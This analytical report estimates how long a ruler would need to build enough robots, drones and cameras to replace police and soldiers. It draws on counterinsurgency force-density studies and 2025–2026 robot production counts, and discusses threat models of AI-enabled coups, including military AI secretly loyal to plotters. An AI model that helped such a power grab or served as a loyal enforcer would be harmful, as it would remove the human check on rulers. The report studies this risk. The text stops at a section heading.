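# How Long It Would Take to Build and Field Enough Robots, Drones and Sensors to Replace Human Enforcers

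## Why rulers depend on human enforcers

Every government relies on enforcers, the people who apply or threaten force on its behalf, such as police officers, gendarmes, soldiers on internal duty and armed guards. Several researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) and political power think that machines could one day do this work, and that a ruler with enough of them would no longer need the cooperation of human enforcers. These researchers have written mostly about what such machines could do and whom they would obey. They have written less about how many robots, drones and sensors a whole country would need, how fast factories could make them, and how many years it would take to replace human enforcers.

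Enforcers spend most of their time on routine work. They watch streets, borders and particular people, and they patrol so that anyone thinking of breaking a rule expects to meet them. They also guard ministries, depots and power stations, disperse crowds, search homes and cars, arrest people and keep them locked up. Watching takes little more than eyes and a way to raise the alarm, but an arrest takes hands, a vehicle and a cell. A ruler needs all of these tasks done, because spotting a forbidden meeting on camera changes little if nobody comes to break it up.

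### The power to refuse

Each of these tasks depends on a person who can refuse to do it, and rulers have fallen when enough people refused at once. Protests against President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar began on 25 September 2025. On 11 October, an army unit called Capsat declared it would "refuse orders to shoot" demonstrators (Clarke, 2025, *Madagascar president says attempted coup under way*). It also told other units to hold their fire (DW, 2025, *Madagascar*). Capsat had played a major role in the 2009 coup that first brought Rajoelina to power. By 14 October, he had fled and a colonel had announced in a national broadcast that the army had taken over (Taha, 2025, *Madagascar protests*).

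The philosopher Hannah Arendt gave a general account of such collapses more than half a century earlier, in *Reflections on Violence* (1969). She pointed out that governments have always outgunned their subjects by so much that better weapons hardly alter the odds. The outcome depends on whether soldiers and police will use the weapons. Once they stop obeying, the arms change hands, as happened within a few hours in the Hungarian Revolution. The mere possibility of disobedience can also force a ruler to bargain. During the student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle of France went in person to see his generals and, according to Arendt, won their support by making concessions to them. She named only one development that could end rulers' dependence on soldiers and police: "robot soldiers", which would let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased.

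Enforcers' ability to refuse orders is a weak check on rulers. Enforcers have carried out many terrible orders, and Arendt noted that powerless regimes can last for years if nobody tests them. In Madagascar, the refusal ended with soldiers in charge. Still, the risk of refusal limits what a ruler can order, but only because the work needs people.

### The argument that machines remove the check

Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, applied this reasoning to modern technology in a March 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She began from a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a leader stays in office by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters whose backing he needs. People who commit violence for a regime expect pay, status and favours, and they can turn on a leader who stops providing them. An autonomous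 weapon, which picks and attacks its targets without a human decision, needs none of these rewards. Roff argued that a leader who also linked such weapons to systems that track people's movements and online activity could intimidate his own coalition instead of rewarding it.

Roff considered two objections. The first is that leaders need bureaucracies as well as guns, and the people who staff them want something in return. She accepted this but answered that every past system of oppression depended on fickle humans, so the past is a poor guide to one that does not. The same lack of precedent also means that nobody has seen automated oppression work. The second objection is that terror rarely lasts, because people eventually rise up. In response, she claimed only that some regimes might survive, depending on their technology and on their access to foreign aid or to revenue that does not come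 from their citizens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a human security apparatus ties a government to its population. First, the government cannot do too much harm to its enforcers or to the part of the population they come from, because enforcers can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, enforcers use discretion, and both individuals and whole organisations can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both ties. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government, which would also weaken protest.

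Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power around, but that AI could replace these people if it outperformed human experts and could control robots as able as human soldiers. They add that developers could make the replacements loyal to a single person, which no ruler can do with an army of humans. Human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders, which they call a crucial check throughout history, would then no longer constrain that person.

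The third step, loyalty, is the most open to dispute. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect pressure to make military systems obey the law, but they worry that this pressure could fail. In one of their scenarios, a country under threat buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. One of their proposed remedies is a command structure in which no single person directs enough machines to stage a coup.

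Machines could also be designed to refuse orders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, accepts that illegitimate power grabs have needed "many hands". It asks Claude to regard itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Machines that reliably followed such a rule would preserve the check that human enforcers provide. But a ruler who buys machines to avoid refusal has every reason to choose ones without it, and the number of machines matters most in that case.

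Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in March 2026 that a single leader could in theory control an army of 10 million autonomous drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). The figure illustrates how far one person's command might reach, but it does not show where the drones would come from, how many could fly on a given day, or whether 10 million is far too many or far too few to police a country.

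### Seizing power and holding it

A small force may be enough to take power. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each, where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in *Seizing Power*, which draws on a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most of the officers he interviewed said that they joined the side more likely to win and that their own politics had little to do with the choice. Plotters therefore try to shape officers' expectations about who will win. Singh calls this "making a fact", which a review in Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

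Davidson described how coups work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters capture a radio station and announce a modest, believable victory, or they call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed, and nobody objects. He applied the same logic to machines, saying that if 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. On this account, factory capacity hardly limits a machine-backed coup, because the plotters need only a modest number of machines in the right places for a few days, and the state may already have bought them.

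An army can seize power without gaining control of the whole country, as happened in Myanmar after the coup of February 2021. At the end of 2025, resistance forces controlled about 38% of the territory and 87 towns, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026). The regime had retaken 15 towns and 26 bases but had not recovered at least 150 other bases. BTI (2026), a country report on political and economic change, uses a broader measure and finds that the junta's monopoly of force is contested in more than two-thirds of the country. Asia Times (2026) reports that the regime holds the capital, the major airports and the centres of Yangon and Mandalay, but that its authority fades quickly beyond them.

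The junta's shortage was partly a shortage of willing people. Desertions increased, and in February 2024 the generals activated a conscription law to keep themselves in power, which according to BTI spread fear and drove many young people out of the country. Conscription does not make soldiers loyal. Myanmar is an extreme case because armed groups had fought the central state for decades before the coup, and most new rulers do not face that kind of opposition. But unarmed resistance can be enough to make a junta give up power. In the same AXRP interview, Davidson mentioned a junta in Ghana that took power and later handed it back because discontent was so widespread that the rest of society would not cooperate.

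Expectations also help rulers hold power. Most people obey most of the time because they think someone would come if they did not, so a small force that can move quickly may keep a large population quiet. But people test that belief every day in thousands of places, and it weakens wherever nobody comes. A coup only has to look convincing for a few days, but a government has to answer calls in provincial towns at all hours, for years, and keep some force in reserve in case several cities rise at once. The number of enforcers required therefore grows with the population, which is why military planners express it as a force density, the number of enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants. The number of machines needed to replace them would have to grow in proportion.

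Replacing enforcers with machines takes time, and the ruler still depends on people in the meantime. Forethought observes that building a significant military force is currently slow and visible and requires many people. It warns that AI could eventually automate the design and manufacture of weapons, which could allow a ruler to build such a force in secret. Until then, the police and soldiers whom the machines are meant to replace can see the build-up, and they are still armed. As long as they do some work that the ruler cannot do without, they can refuse orders or turn on him, although partial automation may already reduce the number of loyal people he needs.

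Soldiers can turn against the rulers who depend on them, as happened in Niger in August 2026. Young soldiers mutinied against the junta that had ruled since a 2023 coup, and the crisis lasted about 24 hours and drew in Russian forces, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). Rulers have long used foreign troops to rely less on their own, but this makes them dependent on whoever sent the troops. Rulers who use machines depend on support staff, the people who operate, repair, supply and supervise the machines, and these people can also refuse to work.

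### Output, fleets and losses

How long the ruler stays exposed depends on a few quantities that matter whenever machines replace workers. Suppose a hospital wants to replace 100 cleaners with floor-cleaning robots. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A hospital cleaner works about 1,750 hours a year, a fifth of the 8,760 hours in a year. A robot spends part of its time charging or awaiting repair. Its availability is the share of all hours in which it is charged and in working order. At 40% availability, it can work twice as many hours as a cleaner. If it cleans only a quarter as much floor per hour, it does half of one cleaner's work over the year, so the hospital needs two robots per cleaner. This number is the replacement ratio, and it means that replacing 100 cleaners takes 200 robots. If the robots cleaned as fast as people, the ratio would fall to one half and the hospital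 would need 50.

The supplier delivers 80 robots a year. This is output. The fleet is the number in service at one time, and it is smaller than the sum of past deliveries because robots wear out, fall down stairs and break beyond repair. The share of the fleet that disappears in a year is the loss rate. If new robots survive their first year, then:

fleet at the end of this year = fleet at the end of last year × (1 − loss rate) + this year's output

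| End of year | Fleet at a 20% loss rate | Fleet at a 50% loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 144 | 120 |
| 3 | 195 | 140 |
| 4 | 236 | 150 |
| 5 | 269 | 155 |

With no losses, the hospital would have its 200 robots after two and a half years. At a 20% loss rate, it would have them early in the fourth year. At 50%, it would never reach 200, because the fleet would level off at 160 robots (the supplier's output of 80 divided by the loss rate of 0.5), when all new robots would go to replacing wrecked ones.

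Growth in output changes the result just as much. If the supplier's output doubles every year (a doubling time of one year), it delivers 160 robots in the second year, and the hospital reaches 200 by the end of that year even at a 50% loss rate. Forecasts for the same robot and building can therefore differ by many years, depending on whether they assume steady output or rapid doubling.

The calculation for a country has three unknowns. The first is how many machines the work requires, which depends on the number of enforcers and the replacement ratio. The second is how many machines the ruler can get, from domestic factories or from abroad, and how fast that supply grows. The third is how long the machines keep working once police and soldiers put them on the street, where they face weather, dead batteries and people who want to break them. Enforcement is harder than cleaning because a regime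 can't delay its response to a crowd until the robots have charged, the way a hospital can leave a corridor until morning.

Any estimate in years also assumes machines that can do the job at all. Cameras and drones already do some of the watching, but most of today's machines cannot search a flat, restrain a struggling person without killing them, or take a prisoner down four flights of stairs. Forethought says its scenarios depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. Manufacturing can begin before development ends, because a factory can turn out robot bodies while engineers are still improving the software. But a software update cannot fix hands that are too weak for an arrest, so a ruler who builds too early may have to build again.

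## Historical studies of how many enforcers a country needs

Most research on how many enforcers it takes to control a country comes from military analysts. They wanted to know how many troops a government should send to restore order abroad, so they mainly studied counterinsurgency, in which a government and its allies fight armed rebels who live among the population. A ruler who wants to replace his own police and soldiers has a different problem, but these studies come closest to measuring how many enforcers he would need if much of the country turned against him. Police statistics show how few a country can manage with in quieter times.

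### Where the figure of 20 per 1,000 comes from

*Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) gave the best-known estimate of how many enforcers a population requires. James Quinlivan, who worked at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, argued that a force should be sized by the population rather than, as was customary, by the number of guerrillas. Most soldiers and police in a campaign against guerrillas stay in one place to protect the people who live there and cut off any help those people might give the rebels, rather than hunting guerrillas. That work grows with the number of inhabitants, so Quinlivan divided the number of soldiers and police in several past operations by the population.

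| Case | Soldiers and police | Population | Force density (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing, United States, 1993 | – | – | 2.3 |
| US Constabulary, occupied Germany | one per 450 civilians | – | 2.2 |
| UN mission, Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention, Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
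| British campaign, Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The famous 20 per 1,000 appears in the last two rows, both British campaigns, but even there the figure depends on who counts as an enforcer. The Malayan total consists of about 40,000 regular soldiers, 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables. It excludes a Home Guard of 210,000, some of whom had no weapons or were not on duty at any given time. Including the Home Guard would raise the density to about 58 per 1,000.

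Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". He thought that a large enough force was necessary for success but did not guarantee it, and he warned that the forces in his table had not always succeeded. The table's lower rows include the UN mission in Cambodia, which had no presence outside the larger towns and no real ability to coerce anyone. They also include Punjab, where the Indian government fought Sikh militants with fewer than six enforcers per 1,000 people, in a campaign that human rights groups condemned for hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Quinlivan drew attention to how many people even that campaign required, so brutality may not let a ruler manage with fewer enforcers.

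The number became politically important in 2003, as The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* recounts. Quinlivan applied 20 per 1,000 to Iraq's 25 million people and calculated that 500,000 foreign troops would be needed. The US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation would take "several hundred thousand", and the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called this "wildly off the mark". The chaos that followed the invasion seemed to prove Shinseki right. In 2006, the US Army and Marine Corps published a counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24, which gave 20 to 25 per 1,000 residents as the usual recommendation and 20 as the commonly accepted minimum. These figures included local police and soldiers as well as foreign troops, and came with a caution that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation.

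Doctrine soon dropped the number. The 2009 joint manual still recommended force density as a measure but gave no figure, and it told planners to allow for the technology available to the force. The 2013 and 2014 revisions left out force levels altogether. The Dupuy Institute thinks this was probably because researchers had by then tested the figure on far more cases.

### Larger samples

McGrath (2006), a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, was an early critic of the 20 per 1,000 standard. *Boots on the Ground* compares seven operations from the previous hundred years, including those in the Philippines, postwar Japan, Malaya and Kosovo, with police departments such as New York's. The book's foreword credits him with showing that the standard rested on "questionable assumptions". His own average comes from campaigns that most people consider successful, so it cannot show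 how small a force would have failed. The foreword also warns that averages can mislead.

The strongest statistical support for the doctrine comes from *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010) selected the 41 large counterinsurgencies with good enough data on troop numbers from an Army database of more than 100 conflicts since the Second World War. For each one, they divided the peak number of troops on the government's side by the population of the area where those troops operated. They then used logistic regression to estimate the probability of success at each force density. The probability was 50% at about 16 troops per 1,000 residents and 75% at about 40.

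Larger forces also lost less often in the raw counts. The government's side lost four of the 25 campaigns with more than 20 troops per 1,000 people, and about 60% of those with fewer. But the chance of success rises slowly as troop density increases. A standard logistic curve through the two published points gives a 55% chance at 20 per 1,000, so the number in the manual doesn't mark a sharp change in the odds. The same curve gives about a one-in-three chance with no troops, so it is a poor guide to very small forces.

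The result also depends on a generous definition of success. Kneece and colleagues counted a campaign as a success if the government's troops avoided military defeat, even if the war was indecisive or the rebels later won politically. On that definition, the p-value for force density was 0.011, so a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 1% of the time if density made no difference. When they counted only outright wins, the p-value rose to 0.251 and the relationship was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that the finding also fails if one changes the population used or the scoring of a few disputed wars.

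A year later, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman published a test on 171 campaigns since the First World War, which The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) summarises. He started from a dataset that Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson had built for a study of mechanised armies and used 400 further sources to add troop numbers, rebel numbers and the size of the contested areas. Like the IDA team, he found that governments did better with more troops per inhabitant in the area of operations, but the gain was small. In one of his models, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 inhabitants raised the probability of success by less than 15 percent. He found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000. If the same held for machines, a ruler who built sixteen times as many would get little extra security.

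### Counting rebels instead of inhabitants

Between 2004 and 2009, a team under Christopher Lawrence at The Dupuy Institute, which studies war through historical data, gathered data on 109 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and analysed 83 of them. The institute reports that force density did not correlate with outcome, but the ratio of government troops to insurgents predicted outcomes well. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, while those with two or fewer usually lost.

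The ratio of troops to insurgents made little difference to who won when an insurgency had only a narrow political base. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time they had five or fewer troops per insurgent, lost half the time with six to ten, and won three-quarters of the time with ten or more.

Lawrence has defended this approach ever since. In The Dupuy Institute's *Estimating Insurgent Force Size*, he puts the requirement at four to ten troops per insurgent, depending on the insurgency's cause, and usually leaves police out of the count. He gives two examples against basing the requirement on population. In Vietnam, the government's side had 88.4 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and lost. In the early 1970s, the Symbionese Liberation Army, an American group of about two dozen people, kidnapped Patty Hearst and robbed banks, and the Los Angeles police dealt with it.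 A requirement of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants across the United States would have meant more than four million troops.

The second example is a little unfair to Quinlivan, whose own table lists 2.3 per 1,000 for an orderly society, but it shows why a single density cannot suit every country. Other researchers also found a link to rebel numbers, but a weaker one. In a British defence ministry study of 34 conflicts, Andrew Hossack estimated a 47% chance of success at ten troops per insurgent and 77% at a hundred. Martin Libicki of RAND, who compiled data on 89 insurgencies, called the relationship "not particularly strong".

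### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which population the studies use. Suppose a country has 10 million people, and the government sends 20,000 troops to fight a revolt in a province of one million. The force density is 20 troops per 1,000 people in the province and 2 per 1,000 in the country. An analyst who uses the national population will record a very thin force, and if the government wins, the case will count as evidence that density hardly matters. Most of the studies that found a relationship between density and outcomes used the population of the area of operations. The main exception is a 2009 study of 42 conflicts by Steven Goode of the Army's Center for Army Analysis, who put the minimum at only 2.8 per 1,000 and found that more troops were needed as violence increased.

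Analysts also disagree about who won. The IDA team compared how five datasets scored the same 36 conflicts and found that all five agreed on only 11, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III*. A colonial power that held every town and then granted independence may have won militarily but lost politically. The political result is what matters to a ruler trying to stay in office, so the IDA's definition of winning probably makes large forces look more effective than they are for that purpose.

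The ratio of enforcers to insurgents is also hard to measure, because rebels do not publish their numbers. Goode and the IDA team refused to use estimates of rebel numbers. Lawrence replies that the estimates are probably off by about 50%, not by a factor of ten, and that random errors of that size barely change the results, as The Dupuy Institute explains. His argument is reasonable for random errors, but it is weaker if governments routinely underestimate rebel numbers in wars they are losing.

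Cause and effect are also hard to separate in all these studies. Governments send more troops where the fighting is worst, so large forces often appear in the wars that were hardest to win. This would hide some of the benefit of extra troops, and it may help explain why Friedman found such a small effect.

The ratio of forces to insurgents is of limited use to a ruler ordering machines years in advance, even if it predicts better. He does not know how many people would take up arms, and replacing the army with robots might change that number. He does know how many people live in the country, so he can plan with force density. The evidence does not support treating 20 per 1,000 as the point at which control begins, but it is a fair figure for a demanding case because Britain fielded forces of that density against armed opposition in two campaigns.

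### Police and security forces in practice

Peacetime police forces are much smaller. *Attributes of criminal justice systems*, by Harrendorf and Smit, collects police numbers that governments reported to United Nations surveys in the early 2000s. The median country had 303 police officers per 100,000 people, or about 3 per 1,000. Regional medians ranged from 187 per 100,000 in Africa to 436 in the Near and Middle East. Population alone explained about 87% of the variation in the size of police forces, and numbers had hardly changed over the previous decade in most countries. Only four countries reported fewer than 100 officers per 100,000 people, and two of those figures were so low that they almost certainly left out part of the police.

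These statistics are rough because some governments count border guards, customs officers or military police and others do not, and the surveys leave out private security guards. More recent European figures are similar. The European Union had 1,537,588 police officers in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025), and eucrim's *Eurostat Statistics on Prisons in 2022* gives 341 per 100,000 people.

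Some states have far more police. Bahrain reported 1,867 officers per 100,000 people and Kuwait 1,065, so Bahrain's police alone came close to the force density of the British campaign in Malaya. Both countries are small, and a large country could not simply scale up their forces. But a large state can also maintain a dense force. According to the Small Arms Survey, Russia had 1,280,000 sworn officers for 143.4 million people in 2017, or about 9 per 1,000.

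China has surprisingly few police for its population. The Small Arms Survey lists 2,893,000 sworn officers there in the same year, or about 2 per 1,000 people, which is below the world median. The count may leave out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security, in which case the density would be higher. It does not cover civilian informants. China has still expanded its police a great deal since the mid-1990s, when it reported about 1.18 million officers to the United Nations, or roughly 1 per 1,000. The two counts may not cover exactly the same forces, but the difference is large.

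East Germany is the classic example of a state that watched its citizens closely. By 1988, its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to BStU, the archive that kept its files. The country had about 16.5 million people, so there were 5.5 full-time employees per 1,000 people, or 17 per 1,000 including informants. These figures exclude the ordinary police and the army.

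Many of the Stasi's employees kept files, inspected passports at border crossings or guarded officials, and never confronted anyone. The informants had other jobs and mostly supplied information. Machines that watch and record could take over much of this work without being able to arrest anybody. A high headcount also does not guarantee a government's survival, since the one the Stasi served collapsed within two years of that count.

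### The requirement for a country of 80 million

The low and high requirements below apply these densities to an invented country of 80 million people. The low case uses the median density of peacetime police forces, which is close to Goode's minimum of 2.8 per 1,000. The high case uses the density of forces in the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland.

| | Low requirement | High requirement |
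|---|---|---|
| Force density | 3 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 |
| Enforcers | 240,000 | 1.6 million |
| On duty at an average moment, at 1,750 hours a year each | 48,000 | 320,000 |
| Insurgents they would outnumber ten to one | 24,000 | 160,000 |

At Russia's density, the same country would have about 710,000 enforcers, roughly a third of the way from the low figure to the high one. Prison staff, whom Harrendorf and Smit count separately from police, would add roughly 40,000 to the low case, based on the median of about 51 per 100,000 people in their data. The last row of the table relates only roughly to Lawrence's work, since he usually excludes police. Still, it shows that a small number of committed fighters, 0.2% of the population in the high case, could overstretch even a large force.

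The low case assumes a public that mostly cooperates. Three police officers per 1,000 people can be enough when people report crimes, give evidence and usually obey without being forced, and when the government can call on an army if the police lose control, as most governments can. If a ruler replaced both the police and the army with machines and lost the public's help as a result, machines that did the work of 240,000 enforcers might not be enough.

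The high case could also be too high because it comes from wars against armed rebels, and in many of the conflicts behind these studies, much of the government's force was foreign. Kneece and colleagues found that forces made up largely of troops from developed countries were less likely to succeed, so a ruler using local forces might need fewer enforcers. An unarmed public puts different demands on a force. It can fill a square with a million people or stop going to work, and none of these studies measured how many enforcers it takes to clear the square or keep a railway running during a strike.

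They also counted people, and a constable in Malaya could question a shopkeeper, search a hut and take a suspect away. A force of 1.6 million machines that could only watch and shoot would have the same density but could not do the same work. The figures of 240,000 and 1.6 million therefore measure the human work to be replaced, and the number of machines needed depends on the replacement ratio.

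## Production figures for robots, drones and cameras

Factories worldwide make tens of millions of robots a year, most of them robot vacuums. This total is many times the 240,000 to 1.6 million enforcers that machines would have to replace in a country of 80 million. But only humanoids, robots with a torso and two arms on legs or a wheeled base, have bodies suited to most of what an enforcer does by hand, and factories make fewer of them than of any other type.

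*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of five types were made in 2025. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement of what each type's body would allow it to do, regardless of its current software.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Enforcement tasks its body suits |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | potentially most, including searches and arrests |
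| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | patrolling, guarding, watching |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | none |
| Drones | about 16 million | watching, following, attacking |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | very few, as most are vacuum cleaners |

If a country of 80 million people had bought every quadruped robot on the market in 2025, it would have had about 1 per 1,000 inhabitants, a third of the median peacetime police density. Buying all the world's humanoid robots as well would have added 0.2 per 1,000.

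Quadrupeds are probably the most useful ground robots a ruler could buy in quantity today. Demand for them already comes largely from inspection, security and surveillance. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and that the cheapest models cost about $1,600. However, a standard quadruped has no hands, so it can find and film an intruder but cannot search or handcuff him.

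The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, also counts service robots, which work outside factory production. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025 and almost 250,000 professional ones. Nearly half of the professional robots move goods, and the next largest groups guide visitors and clean floors. The IFR surveyed 238 suppliers and did not scale its results up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

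### Cameras and other sensors

A ruler could easily find enough cameras. Factories make about 7 billion a year, according to Denain and Rivière. One camera for every ten people in a country of 80 million would take 8 million, or about 0.1% of a year's output. Factories also make about 31 billion MEMS sensors a year, tiny chips that detect things such as movement and pressure.

The 7 billion cameras must include the small modules inside phones, laptops and cars, and a surveillance network also needs mounts, cables, storage and software. Still, cameras are so plentiful that building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's supply. A ruler could therefore automate surveillance before other parts of enforcement. Drones could extend surveillance to places without cameras, and factories made 16 million drones in 2025, more than the number of police in any country.

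### Factory robots as a sign of industrial capacity

A country that installs many factory arms has the kind of factories, suppliers and engineers that could one day make enforcement robots in large numbers. The arms themselves cannot police anyone, since they are usually bolted to the floor and repeat a few movements on parts brought to them. But their joints need motors and reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force, and humanoid robots need the same components. Arms also help to build other robots.

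Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and the number in service reached 5 million. That total is about eight times the number installed in a year because factory robots last for many years in sheltered, predictable work. Robots on the street would face harder conditions and might not last as long.

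China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,000, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer than 25,000. The numbers fall quickly after that, even for large countries such as Brazil, which installed almost 4,300.

The industries that buy robot arms in China are also close to the ones that robot production would need. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists 96,400 installations in electronics, 78,900 in car making and 78,700 in metal and machinery. Chinese suppliers provided 55% of all robots installed in the country, so China also makes them on a large scale.

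### Rival counts of humanoids

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots the world makes. In its first count, the IFR put 2025 sales at about 7,000. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipments, according to Fortune (2026), and another firm, IDC, counted about 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026).

Much of this gap comes from different definitions of a humanoid. The IFR counted only robots taller than 140 cm. It included robots without legs but excluded consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). IDC also counted smaller robots. It credited AgiBot, the Shanghai company that led the market, with about 5,200 humanoids in 2025. Only 1,300 of those were full-size, so a height rule would remove three-quarters of the company's total. For enforcement, the lower count may be the better guide, because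 a robot the height of a ten-year-old would struggle to restrain an adult.

The estimates for the first half of 2026 are higher but no closer together. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports an IDC figure of nearly 25,000.

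Chinese industry groups published much higher numbers. One alliance put shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Another, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, put them at more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The committee said this was 97% of the global total, which would make that total about 41,000.

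The three research firms also published figures for AgiBot and for Unitree, the second-largest maker, so readers can work out how many robots each firm attributes to all other makers.

| Count for January to June 2026 | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | over 5,000 |
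| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Committee of 100 | about 41,000 | – | – | – |

Even for a well-known company like Unitree, Counterpoint's and IDC's estimates differ by 40%. IDC has the highest total of the three firms because it counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers. If any of the three is roughly right about AgiBot and Unitree, the committee's total can be correct only if other makers shipped about 25,000 humanoids in six months, more than double IDC's estimate for them.

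The committee did not disclose how it counted shipments (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). It may have included small educational robots, wheeled machines that other analysts leave out, or robots that makers built for trials or their own use. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China exclude all of these and include only sales to outside customers (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026).

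Whether analysts count robots built, shipped or sold matters less. Unitree's listing prospectus, which Liao cites, shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. The highest figure is only about 10% above the lowest, so this choice could not produce a twofold gap unless other companies had far more unsold stock.

The leading makers' totals also cast doubt on the figure of 40,000. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). AgiBot's total reached 20,000 in September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The whole industry is unlikely to have shipped more in six months than its two dominant companies combined had ever built, unless the committee used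 a very broad definition. A range of 19,000 to 25,000 has better support.

By Smart Analytics Global's count, shipments rose from 5,100 to 19,100 in a year, doubling about every six months. If that pace continued, the lower count would reach the higher one's present level in about six months, so the dispute would shift a timetable by only about that long.

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, continuing the growth in shipments and bringing the total for the first nine months to over 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, the world would make about 64,000 a year. One country would have to buy all of them for almost four years to get 240,000, or for 25 years to get 1.6 million, even if none broke.

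### Targets, capacity and deliveries

Company targets are a poor guide to current output. The American company Agility Robotics says its RoboFab plant will make 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate its actual output at 150 to 500. Unitree plans a factory that would take two years to build and would make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year. Its quadruped target alone exceeds the world's output in 2025.

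UBTECH, a Chinese maker of full-size humanoid robots for factories, sold 1,079 robots in 2025 and ended the year able to make more than 6,000 annually. It delivered about 1,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint, roughly a third of what it could have made in that time. It has still raised its 2026 target for its main series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000, so most of those deliveries would have to come in the second half of the year.

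UBTECH's spare capacity suggests that a lack of buyers, rather than factory space, has held back its output. If that is true of other makers, a government with a large order could get more robots than current shipments imply, without waiting for new factories. But makers' capacity figures may be optimistic, as RoboFab's record suggests.

The price depends heavily on the type of robot. The average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Koetsier, so 240,000 of them would cost about $7 billion. But that average includes many small models. UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from its full-size robots and related services in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per robot. At that price, 240,000 robots would cost about $27 billion.

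### Access outside China

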